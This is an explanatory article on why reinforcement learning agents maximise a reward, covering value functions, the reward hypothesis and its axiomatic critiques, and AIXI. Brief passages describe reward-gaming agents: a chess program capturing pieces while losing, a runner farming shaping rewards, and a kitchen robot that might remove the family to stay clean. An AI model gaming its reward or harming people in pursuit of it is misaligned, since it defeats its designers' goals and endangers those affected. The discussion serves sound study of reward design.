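# Why reinforcement learning agents maximise a reward instead of planning over every possible future

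## Goals, rewards and plans in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act. In supervised learning, the more familiar branch, people supply examples labelled with the right answers, and the system learns to answer new cases correctly. A reinforcement learning system is given no right answers. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it must learn by trial which actions bring the most reward over the long run. Sutton and Barto (2018) state the problem this way in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on the variety that uses neural networks, defines the goal in the same way.

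With unlimited computing power, a machine that understood its surroundings could in principle follow every possible course of action to its end and pick the best. But the number of possible futures multiplies with every step, and a real machine has to act long before it could go through them all. A goal in the form of a reward gives the machine a reason to focus its computation on some futures and neglect others. It also lets the machine reuse what it has worked out about one future when it considers another.

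### Agent, environment, policy, model

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery is in a corridor 21 tiles long. There is an old, slow charger on tile 1, at the left end, and a fast one on tile 21, at the right end.

The *agent* is the part of the robot that makes decisions, and everything else is the *environment*. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including the robot's wheels and battery and the calculation of its reward. The reward defines the agent's task, so an agent that could set its own reward to any number would have no task.

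At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, here the number of the tile under the robot, and chooses an *action*, left or right. It then receives a reward and enters a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is a lengthy search repeated on every tile. A *model* is what the agent uses to predict the result of an action, such as the robot's knowledge that moving right from tile 7 leads to tile 8. *Planning* means using a model to work out what to do before doing it. Many reinforcement learning programs have no model and learn purely by trial and error.

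The theory assumes that a state includes everything about the past that affects the future, a condition known as the Markov property. The tile number meets this condition as long as nothing else in the corridor changes.

### From reward to value

Suppose the robot's designer sets a reward of 10 for reaching the fast charger, 4 for reaching the slow one and 0 for every other step, and the run ends at either charger. The agent's aim is to maximise the *return*, the total of future rewards, usually with later ones counted for less:

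Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Here t is the current step, Gₜ is the return from that step onward, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action taken at step t. The discount rate, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1. A reward on the next step counts in full, and each further step of delay multiplies its weight by γ. The shorter form on the right splits the return into the next reward and the discounted return from the next step onward. Nearly everything else in the theory depends on this split.

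The discount rate, γ, can change what the robot should do. From tile 7, the slow charger is 6 steps away and the fast one is 14. With γ at 0.9, going left has a return of 4 × 0.9⁵, about 2.36, and going right has a return of 10 × 0.9¹³, about 2.54, so the robot should go to the fast charger. With γ at 0.8, the returns are 1.31 and 0.55, so it should go to the slow one. Leaving out discounting can also cause problems. In a puzzle from Sutton and Barto, a maze robot earns 1 for escaping, with no discounting, and never gets better at it because every escape has the same return, however long it takes.

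A *value function* is an estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from an action taken in a state. The reward for standing on tile 8 is zero, but its value under the best policy is about 2.82, because the fast charger is 13 steps away. In choosing between actions the agent compares values, since a step with no reward may lead somewhere good. Under the best possible policy, the values of neighbouring states have to fit together in a particular way, which the Bellman optimality equation expresses:

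v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γv∗(s′)]

The left side, v∗(s), is the value of state s for an agent that acts as well as possible. On the right, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, and r is the reward that may come with it. The term p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability of that next state and reward, given the present state and action. The sum Σ runs over all possible next states and rewards and gives an average weighted by probability, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest average.

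Since the robot's moves always succeed, each action has only one possible outcome and the sum has a single term. From tile 7, moving left gives 0 + 0.9 × 2.62, or 2.36, where 2.62 is the value of tile 6, and moving right gives 0 + 0.9 × 2.82, or 2.54. These are the same figures as before, but this time the agent has looked only one tile ahead. An agent that has the correct values never needs to look further, because the values already reflect everything that can follow.

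### Choosing the reward

The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Researchers dispute it, but a sum of rewards does cover more than some obvious alternatives, such as defining a goal as a state to reach. It can express goals of maintenance, like keeping a battery charged, and settle how much delay is worth accepting for a safer route. Sutton (2022) points out in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker* that defining a goal as a state to reach does neither.

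Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward an agent only for the result they want. A chess program should get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end of the game. It should get no reward for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board. If it were rewarded for captures, it might find a way to capture pieces while losing the game. They describe the reward as a way of telling the agent "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved". Designers can put knowledge of how to play into the program's initial policy or initial value function, where later experience can correct it.

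### Counting futures in the corridor

*Exhaustive planning* evaluates every possible sequence of actions and outcomes up to a *horizon*, the number of steps the agent looks ahead. If the robot has a horizon of 20 steps, just enough to cross the corridor from end to end, and two actions at each step, it must examine 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences.

The alternative is to fill in a table of values, working backwards from the end. With one step left, moving right from tile 20 is worth 10, moving left from tile 2 is worth 4, and every other move is worth nothing. With two steps left, moving right from tile 19 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, where the 10 comes from the row just completed. Each recalculation of a state's estimated value from the values of the states that can follow it is called an *update*. The table needs a separate row for each number of steps remaining, since a charger 14 tiles away is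 worth nothing to a robot with 3 steps left. That makes 21 tiles × 2 actions × 20 rows, or 840 evaluations, although 80 of them are unnecessary because the robot has nothing left to decide on the charger tiles. The table gives the same answer for tile 7 as evaluating the million sequences. With 40 steps, the table needs 1,680 evaluations, while there are more than a trillion sequences.

The table saves computation by merging futures that reach the same state. From tile 7, the robot can go right, right, left; right, left, right; or left, right, right. All three paths end on tile 8 with 17 steps remaining. An exhaustive planner that keeps its sequences separate works through everything that can happen next three times, whereas the table stores one answer for all three.

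This is valid under two conditions. First, rewards must add up. No later choice can change what the robot has already collected, so the best way to continue from tile 8 is the same whichever path led there. Second, the state must capture everything about the past that affects future rewards, a condition that is easy to break. Suppose the robot earned a point for each dirty tile it cleaned, and only its starting tile was clean. The path that began by going left has cleaned tiles 6 and 8, and the path that went right twice has cleaned 8 and 9. Both end on tile 8 but leave different tiles dirty, so the two futures no longer merge.

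The remedy is to include in the state which tiles are dirty. A table covering every combination of clean and dirty tiles would then have 21 × 2²¹ states, about 44 million, which is worse than listing the sequences. Richard Bellman, the mathematician behind the equation, called this kind of growth the curse of dimensionality. Most of these states could never occur here, because a robot that starts on tile 7 always clears an unbroken stretch of floor. Only 1,155 combinations of stretch and position are possible, so an agent that considered only those would again have a small problem.

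Sutton and Barto note that with n states and k actions there are kⁿ policies that assign a fixed action to each state, and a direct search has to examine every one. Dynamic programming, the family of methods that fill in tables of values, needs a number of operations that grows only as a polynomial in n and k. For a large enough problem, even that is too many. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and in 2018 Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers then available, although the rules are fully known and the board shows everything that matters. They describe solving the equation outright as "akin to an exhaustive search". Merging futures greatly reduces the search, but an agent in a large world still has to leave most states out.

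### What "unconstrained" planning can mean

People who contrast reward maximisation with unconstrained planning may mean either planning without a limit on computation or planning without a goal.

An exhaustive planner plans without a limit on computation. Sutton and Barto describe a case with two actions and two possible rewards, where the agent does not know at the outset which action yields more reward. To find the ideal balance between trying things out and using what it has learned, the agent could in principle consider every chain of actions and rewards over 1,000 steps and choose the best first move. The tree of possibilities would have 2²⁰⁰⁰ leaves, a number with more than 600 digits. AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible future, is also an exhaustive planner. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) notes that in a rich enough environment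 the amount an agent would need to learn can be infinite, which puts the optimal policy out of reach. It proposes weighing the effort that goes into a decision against the quality of that decision. All of these planners, including the ideal ones, have a reward to maximise, but they differ in how much computing they can do.

Planning without a goal fails for a different reason, and more computing does not help. With a perfect model and unlimited time but no reward, the robot can work out that going left leads to the slow charger in 6 steps and going right leads to the fast one in 14. It can list all 1,048,576 sequences and where each one ends. But it still has no basis for choosing a direction, because nothing makes one sequence better than another.

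Reward maximisation and planning are compatible. In Sutton's account of an intelligent agent, the model simulates the effects of various actions, the value function evaluates the outcomes, and the policy shifts toward the actions with better outcomes. Sutton and Barto treat planning and learning as almost the same process, except that planning uses simulated experience and learning uses real experience. An agent's designer therefore has to decide how selective the planning should be.

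A planner needs only some ranking of outcomes, and that ranking need not take the form of a reward. A designer could rank whole 20-step journeys from best to worst. But the planner would then have to complete each journey before evaluating it, and it could not assume that two journeys that meet on tile 8 should continue in the same way. The small table depends on ranking journeys by a sum of rewards, which can be calculated step by step.

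### Three jobs for one number

In the corridor the reward does three separate jobs, which are easy to run together because a single number does them all.

The reward ranks futures. The values 10 and 4, together with the discount rate, determine which journeys are better than others. An agent with unlimited computation and a perfect model would need the reward only for this ranking.

Rewards also let the robot learn without a model. Suppose it has none and wanders with every value estimate set to zero. The first time it steps from tile 20 onto the fast charger, it receives 10, and a simple learning rule moves its estimate for tile 20 part of the way there, say halfway, to 5. The next time it passes from tile 19 to tile 20, the estimate for tile 19 moves halfway toward 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. Over many runs the values spread back along the corridor. Sutton and Barto use a rule of this kind for a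 noughts-and-crosses player, which learns to set multi-move traps for a careless opponent without modelling that opponent or searching through sequences of moves.

The reward can also direct computation, which matters most in problems as large as backgammon. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's program from the early 1990s, learned its value function by playing against itself and eventually played at the level of the best humans. Sutton and Barto remark that it may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions. This does little harm, since those positions never come up in games against experts. During play, it also searched selectively a few moves ahead and used its learned values to evaluate the positions where the search stopped. Searching deeper produced better moves but took longer.

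In TD-Gammon, the value function guided the search, but the program had to play a great many games before that function was useful. A reward alone may give no guidance. Until the robot has found a charger, every tile has an estimated value of zero, so the reward gives it no reason to look in one direction rather than another.

A number that ranks futures correctly can therefore be a poor guide for an agent with limited abilities, which complicates the advice about chess. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, a 2010 paper, separates the designer's goal from the reward that the agent maximises. It gives examples in which a reward that differs from the goal makes up for an agent's limits, such as how many steps ahead it can plan. A chess program that looks only three moves ahead will seldom see a win or a loss, so for most of the game a reward for winning gives it no basis for choosing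 between moves. The designer would still judge the program by its wins, but a small reward for capturing pieces might help it win more often, at the risk that Sutton and Barto warn of.

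## Can every goal be written as a reward?

The reward hypothesis is that a designer's goal, though distinct from the agent's reward, can always be expressed as a reward. Sutton and Barto write that all goals and purposes can be "well thought of" in this way, and they credit the suggestion to the reinforcement learning researcher Michael Littman. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, attributes it to Sutton and dates it to 2004.

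Sutton and Barto support the hypothesis with examples. A robot learning to walk gets a reward in proportion to its forward motion, a maze robot gets −1 for every step until it escapes, and a robot that collects empty cans gets 1 per can. These examples show that rewards are flexible, but they cannot prove a claim about all goals. The hypothesis also cannot be proved or refuted until someone defines "goal" and "well thought of" more precisely.

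### Reward as a theory of intelligence

In *Reward is enough*, Sutton and three colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed the bolder idea that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021). This idea concerns the abilities an agent would need to pursue even one goal well. They distinguish it from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can state.

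The main example in "Reward is enough" is a squirrel whose reward is a full stomach. To stay fed, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places and mislead other squirrels about them. This simple reward therefore requires perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence, because the squirrel lives in a complicated world. The choice of reward may hardly matter, since an agent that gets 1 for each round pebble might end up studying tides, quarrying stone or founding a company to collect pebbles. If this is right, a designer does not have to make planning a separate objective, because an agent in a rich enough world would plan in order to get more reward.

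Silver and colleagues cite as evidence AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to balance influence against territory, although nobody had set either as an objective. They acknowledge that such games are far narrower than the natural world. They do not guarantee how fast an agent would learn, and accept that learning can fail altogether in some artificial environments.

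Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises another of their examples, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect it to learn to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that it could also get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. A person would have to supply the constraints and revise them whenever a toddler or a parakeet joined the household. This is a serious problem for anyone building such a robot, but it only slightly weakens the thesis about abilities, because the robot would need perception and planning to remove them too.

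Glukhov's examples from economics raise a more fundamental problem. Most innovators can expect little or no financial gain, and many criminals would earn more from legal work. Defenders of the thesis can answer that people have rewards other than money, such as a sense of calling. Glukhov objects that once the reward includes every motive and circumstance, nobody can tell what a person is maximising, or how the person would know. The thesis then fits any behaviour.

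Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept reward maximisation but object to reducing the reward to a single number. Animals have to deal with hunger, thirst and pain on different time scales, since pain needs attention at once while hunger can wait for hours. Silver and colleagues had written that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums miss some good compromises. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. If the two weights add up to 1, the third route always gets 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights makes the robot take the balanced route.

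But a single number does not have to be a weighted sum. The designer could wait until the end of the route and give the lower of the two scores as the reward, which comes to 0, 0 and 4. The example counts against adding objectives together step by step, but a reward based on the whole route could still work. There is also a practical reason to give an agent several numbers, even where one would state the goal correctly. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that learns about speed and safety separately can adapt almost at once when its owner's priorities change, while an agent that has only ever received the combined reward has to learn again.

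### A task that defeats the simplest rewards

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) made the first systematic test of the reward hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through a reward. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible runs of a fixed length. The reward must be a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. They found tasks of each kind that no Markov reward can express.

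One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the robot's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. A reward captures the task if these four have a higher value than every other policy. A reward of 1 for each move to the right makes "always right" better than "always up", which should be just as acceptable. A reward of 1 for every move makes the four equal, but a robot that zigzags then does equally well.

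A version with only two tiles shows that no cleverer reward will work. Put the tiles in a loop, so that a step clockwise or anticlockwise from either one leads to the other. Let C₁ and A₁ be the rewards for moving clockwise and anticlockwise from tile 1, and C₂ and A₂ the rewards for the same moves from tile 2. A robot that starts on tile 1 has four policies:

| Move from tile 1 | Move from tile 2 | Acceptable? | Return from the first two steps |
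|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | Clockwise | Yes | C₁ + γC₂ |
| Anticlockwise | Anticlockwise | Yes | A₁ + γA₂ |
| Clockwise | Anticlockwise | No | C₁ + γA₂ |
| Anticlockwise | Clockwise | No | A₁ + γC₂ |

After that the same two rewards repeat for ever, which multiplies all four returns by the same factor. The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to C₁ + A₁ + γ(C₂ + A₂), and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones.

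The correct move from tile 2 depends on what the robot did on tile 1, and the reward cannot depend on that. The same problem arises on a full grid if the robot may start anywhere. Moving right and moving up would both have to be best on every tile, and then any mixture of the two would be best too. In a blog post about the work, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give the example of circling an obstacle in either direction, which a reward cannot express for the same reason.

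Adding the last move to the state fixes the problem. The designer can then give a reward of 0 for repeating the last move and −1 for changing direction, with the first move free. Every run in a straight line has a return of 0, and every other run has a negative return. A grid of 100 tiles now has 500 states, because the last move may be any of four directions or none yet. That increase is manageable, but remembering the last ten moves would multiply the number of states by about a million. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

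They also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights reflect how often and how soon the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring acceptable policies to have higher values than the others therefore gives a list of linear inequalities, which a standard method, linear programming, can solve or show to be unsolvable. The list stays short because acceptable policies need to be compared only with those that differ from them by a single action. The answer holds only for the environments Alice has in mind, though. A task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

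To see how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. But designers do not pick acceptable policies at random, so we can learn little from these proportions about how often the problem would come up in practice.

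Another experiment used a task for which a reward does exist. On a small grid with a fire and a goal, the robot slipped sideways 35% of the time, and the acceptable policies kept well clear of the fire. A reward built by the paper's method quickly taught the robot one of these policies. The usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire looks natural, but it led to slightly different behaviour because it defines a slightly different task.

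### Five conditions on preferences

Two years later, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They describe a goal as a preference between *histories*, which are possible sequences of an agent's observations and actions, rather than as a set of policies. Since actions can have uncertain results, the preference also covers lotteries over histories. A ≿ B means that lottery A is at least as good as lottery B, and A ∼ B means that they are equally good. The lottery pA + (1 − p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. One policy is better than another if, from some step onward, the history it has produced so far is always preferable.

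The first four conditions, or axioms, come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory.

*Completeness* means that for any two lotteries A and B, A ≿ B or B ≿ A, or both. Suppose a couple want their robot to do whatever they both prefer. If one wants the kitchen cleaned first and the other wants the hall, this goal ranks neither option above the other, but it doesn't make them equal either. If they were equal, cleaning the kitchen slightly better would make starting there the preferred option. Here it might not, because the person who wants the hall cleaned first might still prefer that.

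*Transitivity* means that if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Bowling and colleagues think no coherent goal could violate it, but majority rule can violate it. Suppose three housemates want the robot to follow the majority. The first ranks the rooms kitchen, hall, bedroom; the second, hall, bedroom, kitchen; and the third, bedroom, kitchen, hall. Two of the three prefer the kitchen to the hall, two prefer the hall to the bedroom, and two prefer the bedroom to the kitchen.

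*Independence* means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which one is preferred. Formally, pA + (1 − p)C ≿ pB + (1 − p)C holds exactly when A ≿ B, for every probability p strictly between 0 and 1. A limit on an average can violate this axiom. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while keeping its average daily energy use within a limit. Each day, it can deliver one parcel and use one unit more than the limit, or stay in and use one unit less. Tossing a coin each day to decide (A) averages half a parcel and meets the limit. Delivering every day (B) exceeds the limit, so A is better. But if each is mixed equally with staying in every day (C), the mixture with B averages half a parcel and meets the limit, while the mixture with A averages only a quarter, so the preference reverses.

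If each plan is mixed half and half with staying in (C), the mixture with A averages a quarter of a parcel and stays under the energy budget. The mixture with B averages half a parcel and exactly meets the budget, so it is now better. The numbers come from an example that Bowling and colleagues use to show that the hypothesis does not cover goals with constraints of this kind.

*Continuity* means that if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B, so that the gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. "Safety first", taken literally, violates this. Let A be a safe delivery, B staying in, and C an injury to a passer-by. Staying in is better whenever p is below 1, because there is some chance of injury, and delivering is better when p is exactly 1, so no p makes the two equally good. Vamplew and colleagues give such priorities, where a second objective matters only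 when the first is tied, as an example of something a single number cannot represent.

In a particular environment with a limited number of policies, a large penalty can still produce the same choices. Suppose any two policies with different injury risks differ by at least one in a million, and deliveries are worth at most 10 points in total. A penalty of more than 10 million points per injury will then always outweigh the deliveries. If the risks are closer together in another environment, the same penalty may be too small.

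Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these four axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns each history a number such that preferred lotteries have higher expected utility. This proves a weak form of the reward hypothesis, because the designer can reward the agent at each step with the change in the utility of its whole history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering the entire history, which neither a limited agent nor a limited designer can do.

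The fifth axiom removes the need for that memory. Write t for a single step, consisting of an observation and an action, and t·A for that step followed by A. Bowling and colleagues call the axiom *temporal γ-indifference*:

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A

The discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from one kind of step to another. If it equals 1, each side is a coin toss. The left side gives either A after the extra step or B without it, and the right side gives either B after the extra step or A without it. The axiom requires the agent not to care which of the two the extra step delays. In terms of utility, the axiom reads:

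u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

An earlier step can thus shrink the difference between two continuations or leave it as it was, but it can never reverse their order. If B is the empty history, with a utility of zero, and r(t) is the utility of the single step t, this becomes:

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

This is the familiar split of the return into the next reward and the discounted return from then on. The theorem is that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ represent it in this way. The reward is then fixed except for its unit.

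Ordinary goals that break the fifth axiom are easy to find. Suppose a care robot should give a patient one pill a day. Giving a pill is better than not giving one if the robot hasn't yet given one that day, and worse if it has. The goal of always moving in the same direction also breaks the axiom, because a clockwise move from tile 2 is better if the first move was clockwise and worse if it was counterclockwise. Both problems can be fixed by making the reward depend on more of the past. For the care robot, a pill box with a compartment for each day would be enough, because an empty compartment shows that the day's pill has been given.

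The fifth axiom also reduces the computation needed for planning. It applies to goals the same requirement that let the corridor's table of values merge paths that met on the same tile. A goal that satisfies the axiom suits an agent that must save computation, because the agent has fewer futures to evaluate separately than it would if the goal broke the axiom.

### Where the theorem leaves the critics

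Bowling and colleagues say their result neither confirms nor refutes the reward hypothesis. Anyone who objects to the hypothesis can now say which axiom they reject. Bowling and colleagues reply to the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing how people pursue a goal from whether the goal can be stated rationally. Objections about risk are harder to match to an axiom, because "risk aversion" can mean two things.

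An agent might value its total reward at the square root of that total, so that each further point matters less than the one before. This preference satisfies the first four axioms. The agent only has to track its running total, since the value of the next point depends on it. Silver and colleagues' claim that a single number can represent risk-averse utilities is right for cases like this one.

Or the agent might subtract a penalty for variance, which measures how widely its possible totals are spread. In Bowling and colleagues' example, the agent randomly receives 0 or 1 and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the penalty is large, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that its total is always 1. They trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first number to the state. The agent can then choose correctly in this example, but a variance penalty also violates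 independence.

Suppose the penalty is three times the variance. A certain 1 then scores higher than a certain 0. If we replace each option with a coin toss between that option and 0, the second is still a certain 0, but the first now has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. Its score is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, which is worse than the certain 0. This reversal happens however much memory the agent has.

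Using several rewards at once also gets around the limits of a single reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), by Miura, proves that a reward made up of several numbers can capture any set of acceptable deterministic policies, including sets that a single number can't. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power comes from breaking at least one of the axioms. The more one wants, say, a strict priority for safety, the more reason one has to question the axioms rather than the use of several numbers.

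### Other ways of stating a goal

Some of the researchers behind these theorems now think that the field relies too heavily on reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list three habits of thought they would like to change. The field has precise models of environments but no standard model of an agent, and they want one. It also treats learning as a search for a solution, after which the agent can stop, while they would study agents that keep adapting indefinitely. The third habit is the reward hypothesis, which they would keep in a qualified form. They admit that "dogma" is too harsh a word for it.

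They say designers should know what they give up when they write down a reward. They worry most about the completeness axiom. A designer may see no common measure for happiness and justice, or for a walk on the beach and breakfast, but any reward that covers both sets an exchange rate between them. They want more work on goals with constraints, goals stated in logic, and open-ended goals.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem of Bowling and colleagues but argues that open-ended evolution is directed toward goals in a different way. A bacterium regulates its acidity and moves toward food within its lifetime, while the goal these activities serve operates across generations. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only goals that amount to a preference between histories.

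*A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls the reward hypothesis a barrier to progress and proposes doing without reward functions. Its example is the Zelda video games, where a player must complete a long chain of subtasks. According to the paper, no known way of breaking a value function into parts can solve a problem of that size when the reward comes only at the end, even with a perfect model of the game. The goal is still easy to write as a reward of 1 for finishing the game, but the paper objects that this reward does nothing to guide the agent's computation along the way. It proposes that the agent instead predict when it will reach particular subgoals or violate particular constraints, and reuse those predictions across tasks.

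Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, offer a way to separate the two complaints. They compare a reward to a sentence and the preference it expresses to the sentence's meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different rewards can express the same preference, just as "eat out less" and "cook at home more" describe nearly the same goal. One version may still be much easier to plan with, since it is simpler to start from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

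A classic result on *reward shaping*, adding rewards for progress along the way, illustrates this. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. She could then earn endless rewards by slowing down and speeding up again. To leave the best policy unchanged in general, each added reward must equal the change in some measure of progress, so that losing progress subtracts as much reward as regaining it adds.

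A chess designer could use the same method to reward captures without the danger that Sutton and Barto warn of. The program would gain points for taking pieces, lose points when its own pieces were taken, and have its balance from captures reset to zero at the end of the game. Its total would then depend only on the result, so the goal would stay the same, but the points would help a program that looks only three moves ahead choose its moves.

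### What a designer pays for a reward

A goal can be written as a reward without enlarging the state when the agent's observations are enough to work out what each step is worth, and the value of a run is the discounted sum of its steps. Reaching a charger, winning at chess and collecting cans are all goals of this kind. If a goal satisfies the first four axioms but depends on the past, the designer has to add the relevant history to the state. Remembering the last move multiplies the number of states by 5, while remembering which of 21 tiles are dirty multiplies it by about two million.

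Giving an agent memory allows more goals to be written as rewards. For example, Abel and Ho cite a 2025 method that adds a running total to what the agent takes into account, which allows for goals such as keeping the total of some quantity within a given range.

When a goal breaks one of the first four axioms, the designer has to change the goal before any reward can express it. The couple must decide whose preference counts for more, and the housemates must find some way to break the cycle. Sometimes the change improves the goal. A delivery robot that put safety strictly first would never leave its dock, because nearly everything it does outdoors carries some risk of injury. Its owner must already have some exchange rate between safety and deliveries in mind. A limit on average energy use, however, is already a sensible goal, and no exchange rate between parcels and energy reproduces it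 in every case.

The alternative is to state the goal in another form, which does not always make planning harder. Abel and Ho compare ways to state goals and find that goals with constraints can express more than a Markov reward and still allow dynamic programming. Strict priorities can also express more, but they do not allow dynamic programming, so the agent loses the main saving that a reward offers over working through every future.

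## AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every possible future

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that works through every possible future before each action. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 as a definition of ideal intelligence. Nobody can build it, because it would need unlimited time and memory. At the start, it knows nothing about its environment except that some computer program could produce everything it will observe.

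Like the robot in the corridor, AIXI maximises a reward. It differs from practical agents only in how it decides what to do. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) points out that unlimited computation would not make artificial intelligence trivial. It would solve chess, because the rules define winning, but someone would have to define good driving before it could solve how to drive a car. In Hutter's account, people supply the reward because they want to decide what counts as good.

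### Reading the formula from the inside out

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write AIXI's choice of action in a single line. With m for the last step within the horizon, it is:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₜ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

At step t the agent takes action aₜ and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The round brackets after each max or Σ show what it ranges over, and "arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

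The innermost sum, Σ(q), is used for prediction. Each q is a computer program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The sum includes every program that, given the agent's actions as input, outputs exactly the percepts in the history under consideration, past and future. Each program is a hypothesis about how the environment works. A 10-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and every extra bit halves the weight. AIXI therefore favours simple explanations, but it discards a hypothesis only if the agent's observations contradict it. Hutter took this scheme from Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction.

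The next term is the sum of rewards, rₜ + … + rₘ. AIXI multiplies this sum by the weight of the programs, so a future with high reward counts for little if only long, contrived programs predict it.

The rest of the formula alternates between averaging over what the environment may do and maximising over what the agent may do. Like the corridor's table, the calculation works backwards from the last step. For every history that could lead there, it averages over the possible last percepts and keeps the best last action. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) attributes AIXI's ability to plan to this alternation.

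The Bellman equation alternates in the same way, but AIXI's "state" is its entire history of actions and percepts, so the theory needs neither the Markov property nor a predefined list of states.

### Two levers

Suppose AIXI has two pulls to make on a choice of two levers, and only two hypotheses are left. Under the first, lever A always gives a reward of 1 and lever B always gives 0. Under the second, the rewards are reversed. If the program for the first hypothesis is two bits shorter, its weight is four times as large. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

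| First pull | Total if A is the paying lever (0.8) | Total if B is the paying lever (0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |
| B | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 |

Either pull shows which lever pays, so the second pull always earns 1, and the agent should start with A.

The order of the maxima and averages matters. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, its best plan would be to pull A twice, for an expected total of 1.6. In the formula, the maximum over the second action is inside the average over the first percept, so the second pull can depend on the result of the first. This raises the expected total by 0.2.

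The same calculation determines when the agent experiments. Suppose there is also a lever C that always gives a reward of 0.85. With one pull left, C is better than A, which has an expected reward of 0.8. With two pulls left, starting with C gives at most 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7, while starting with A still gives 1.8. AIXI therefore gives up a little reward now to learn something it can use later, without needing an added bonus for curiosity.

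Veness and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong such an agent's predictions can be. If the true hypothesis starts with weight w, the expected sum of the agent's squared prediction errors over its whole life is at most −ln w. Suppose B is the paying lever. Its hypothesis started at 0.2, so the limit is about 1.61. The agent predicts that A will pay with probability 0.8 and pay nothing with probability 0.2, then pulls A and gets nothing. Both probabilities were off by 0.8, so the squared errors add up to 1.28, and the agent makes no more mistakes after that. For AIXI itself, each extra bit in the shortest program for the true environment raises the limit by about 0.69. The limit covers only predictions about the results of actions the agent takes.

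### Why no computer can run it

Each pull has two possible actions and two possible percepts, so two pulls give 16 possible histories and 20 pulls give 4²⁰, about 1.1 trillion. In the corridor, 20 steps gave only 2²⁰ sequences because each move had only one possible outcome.

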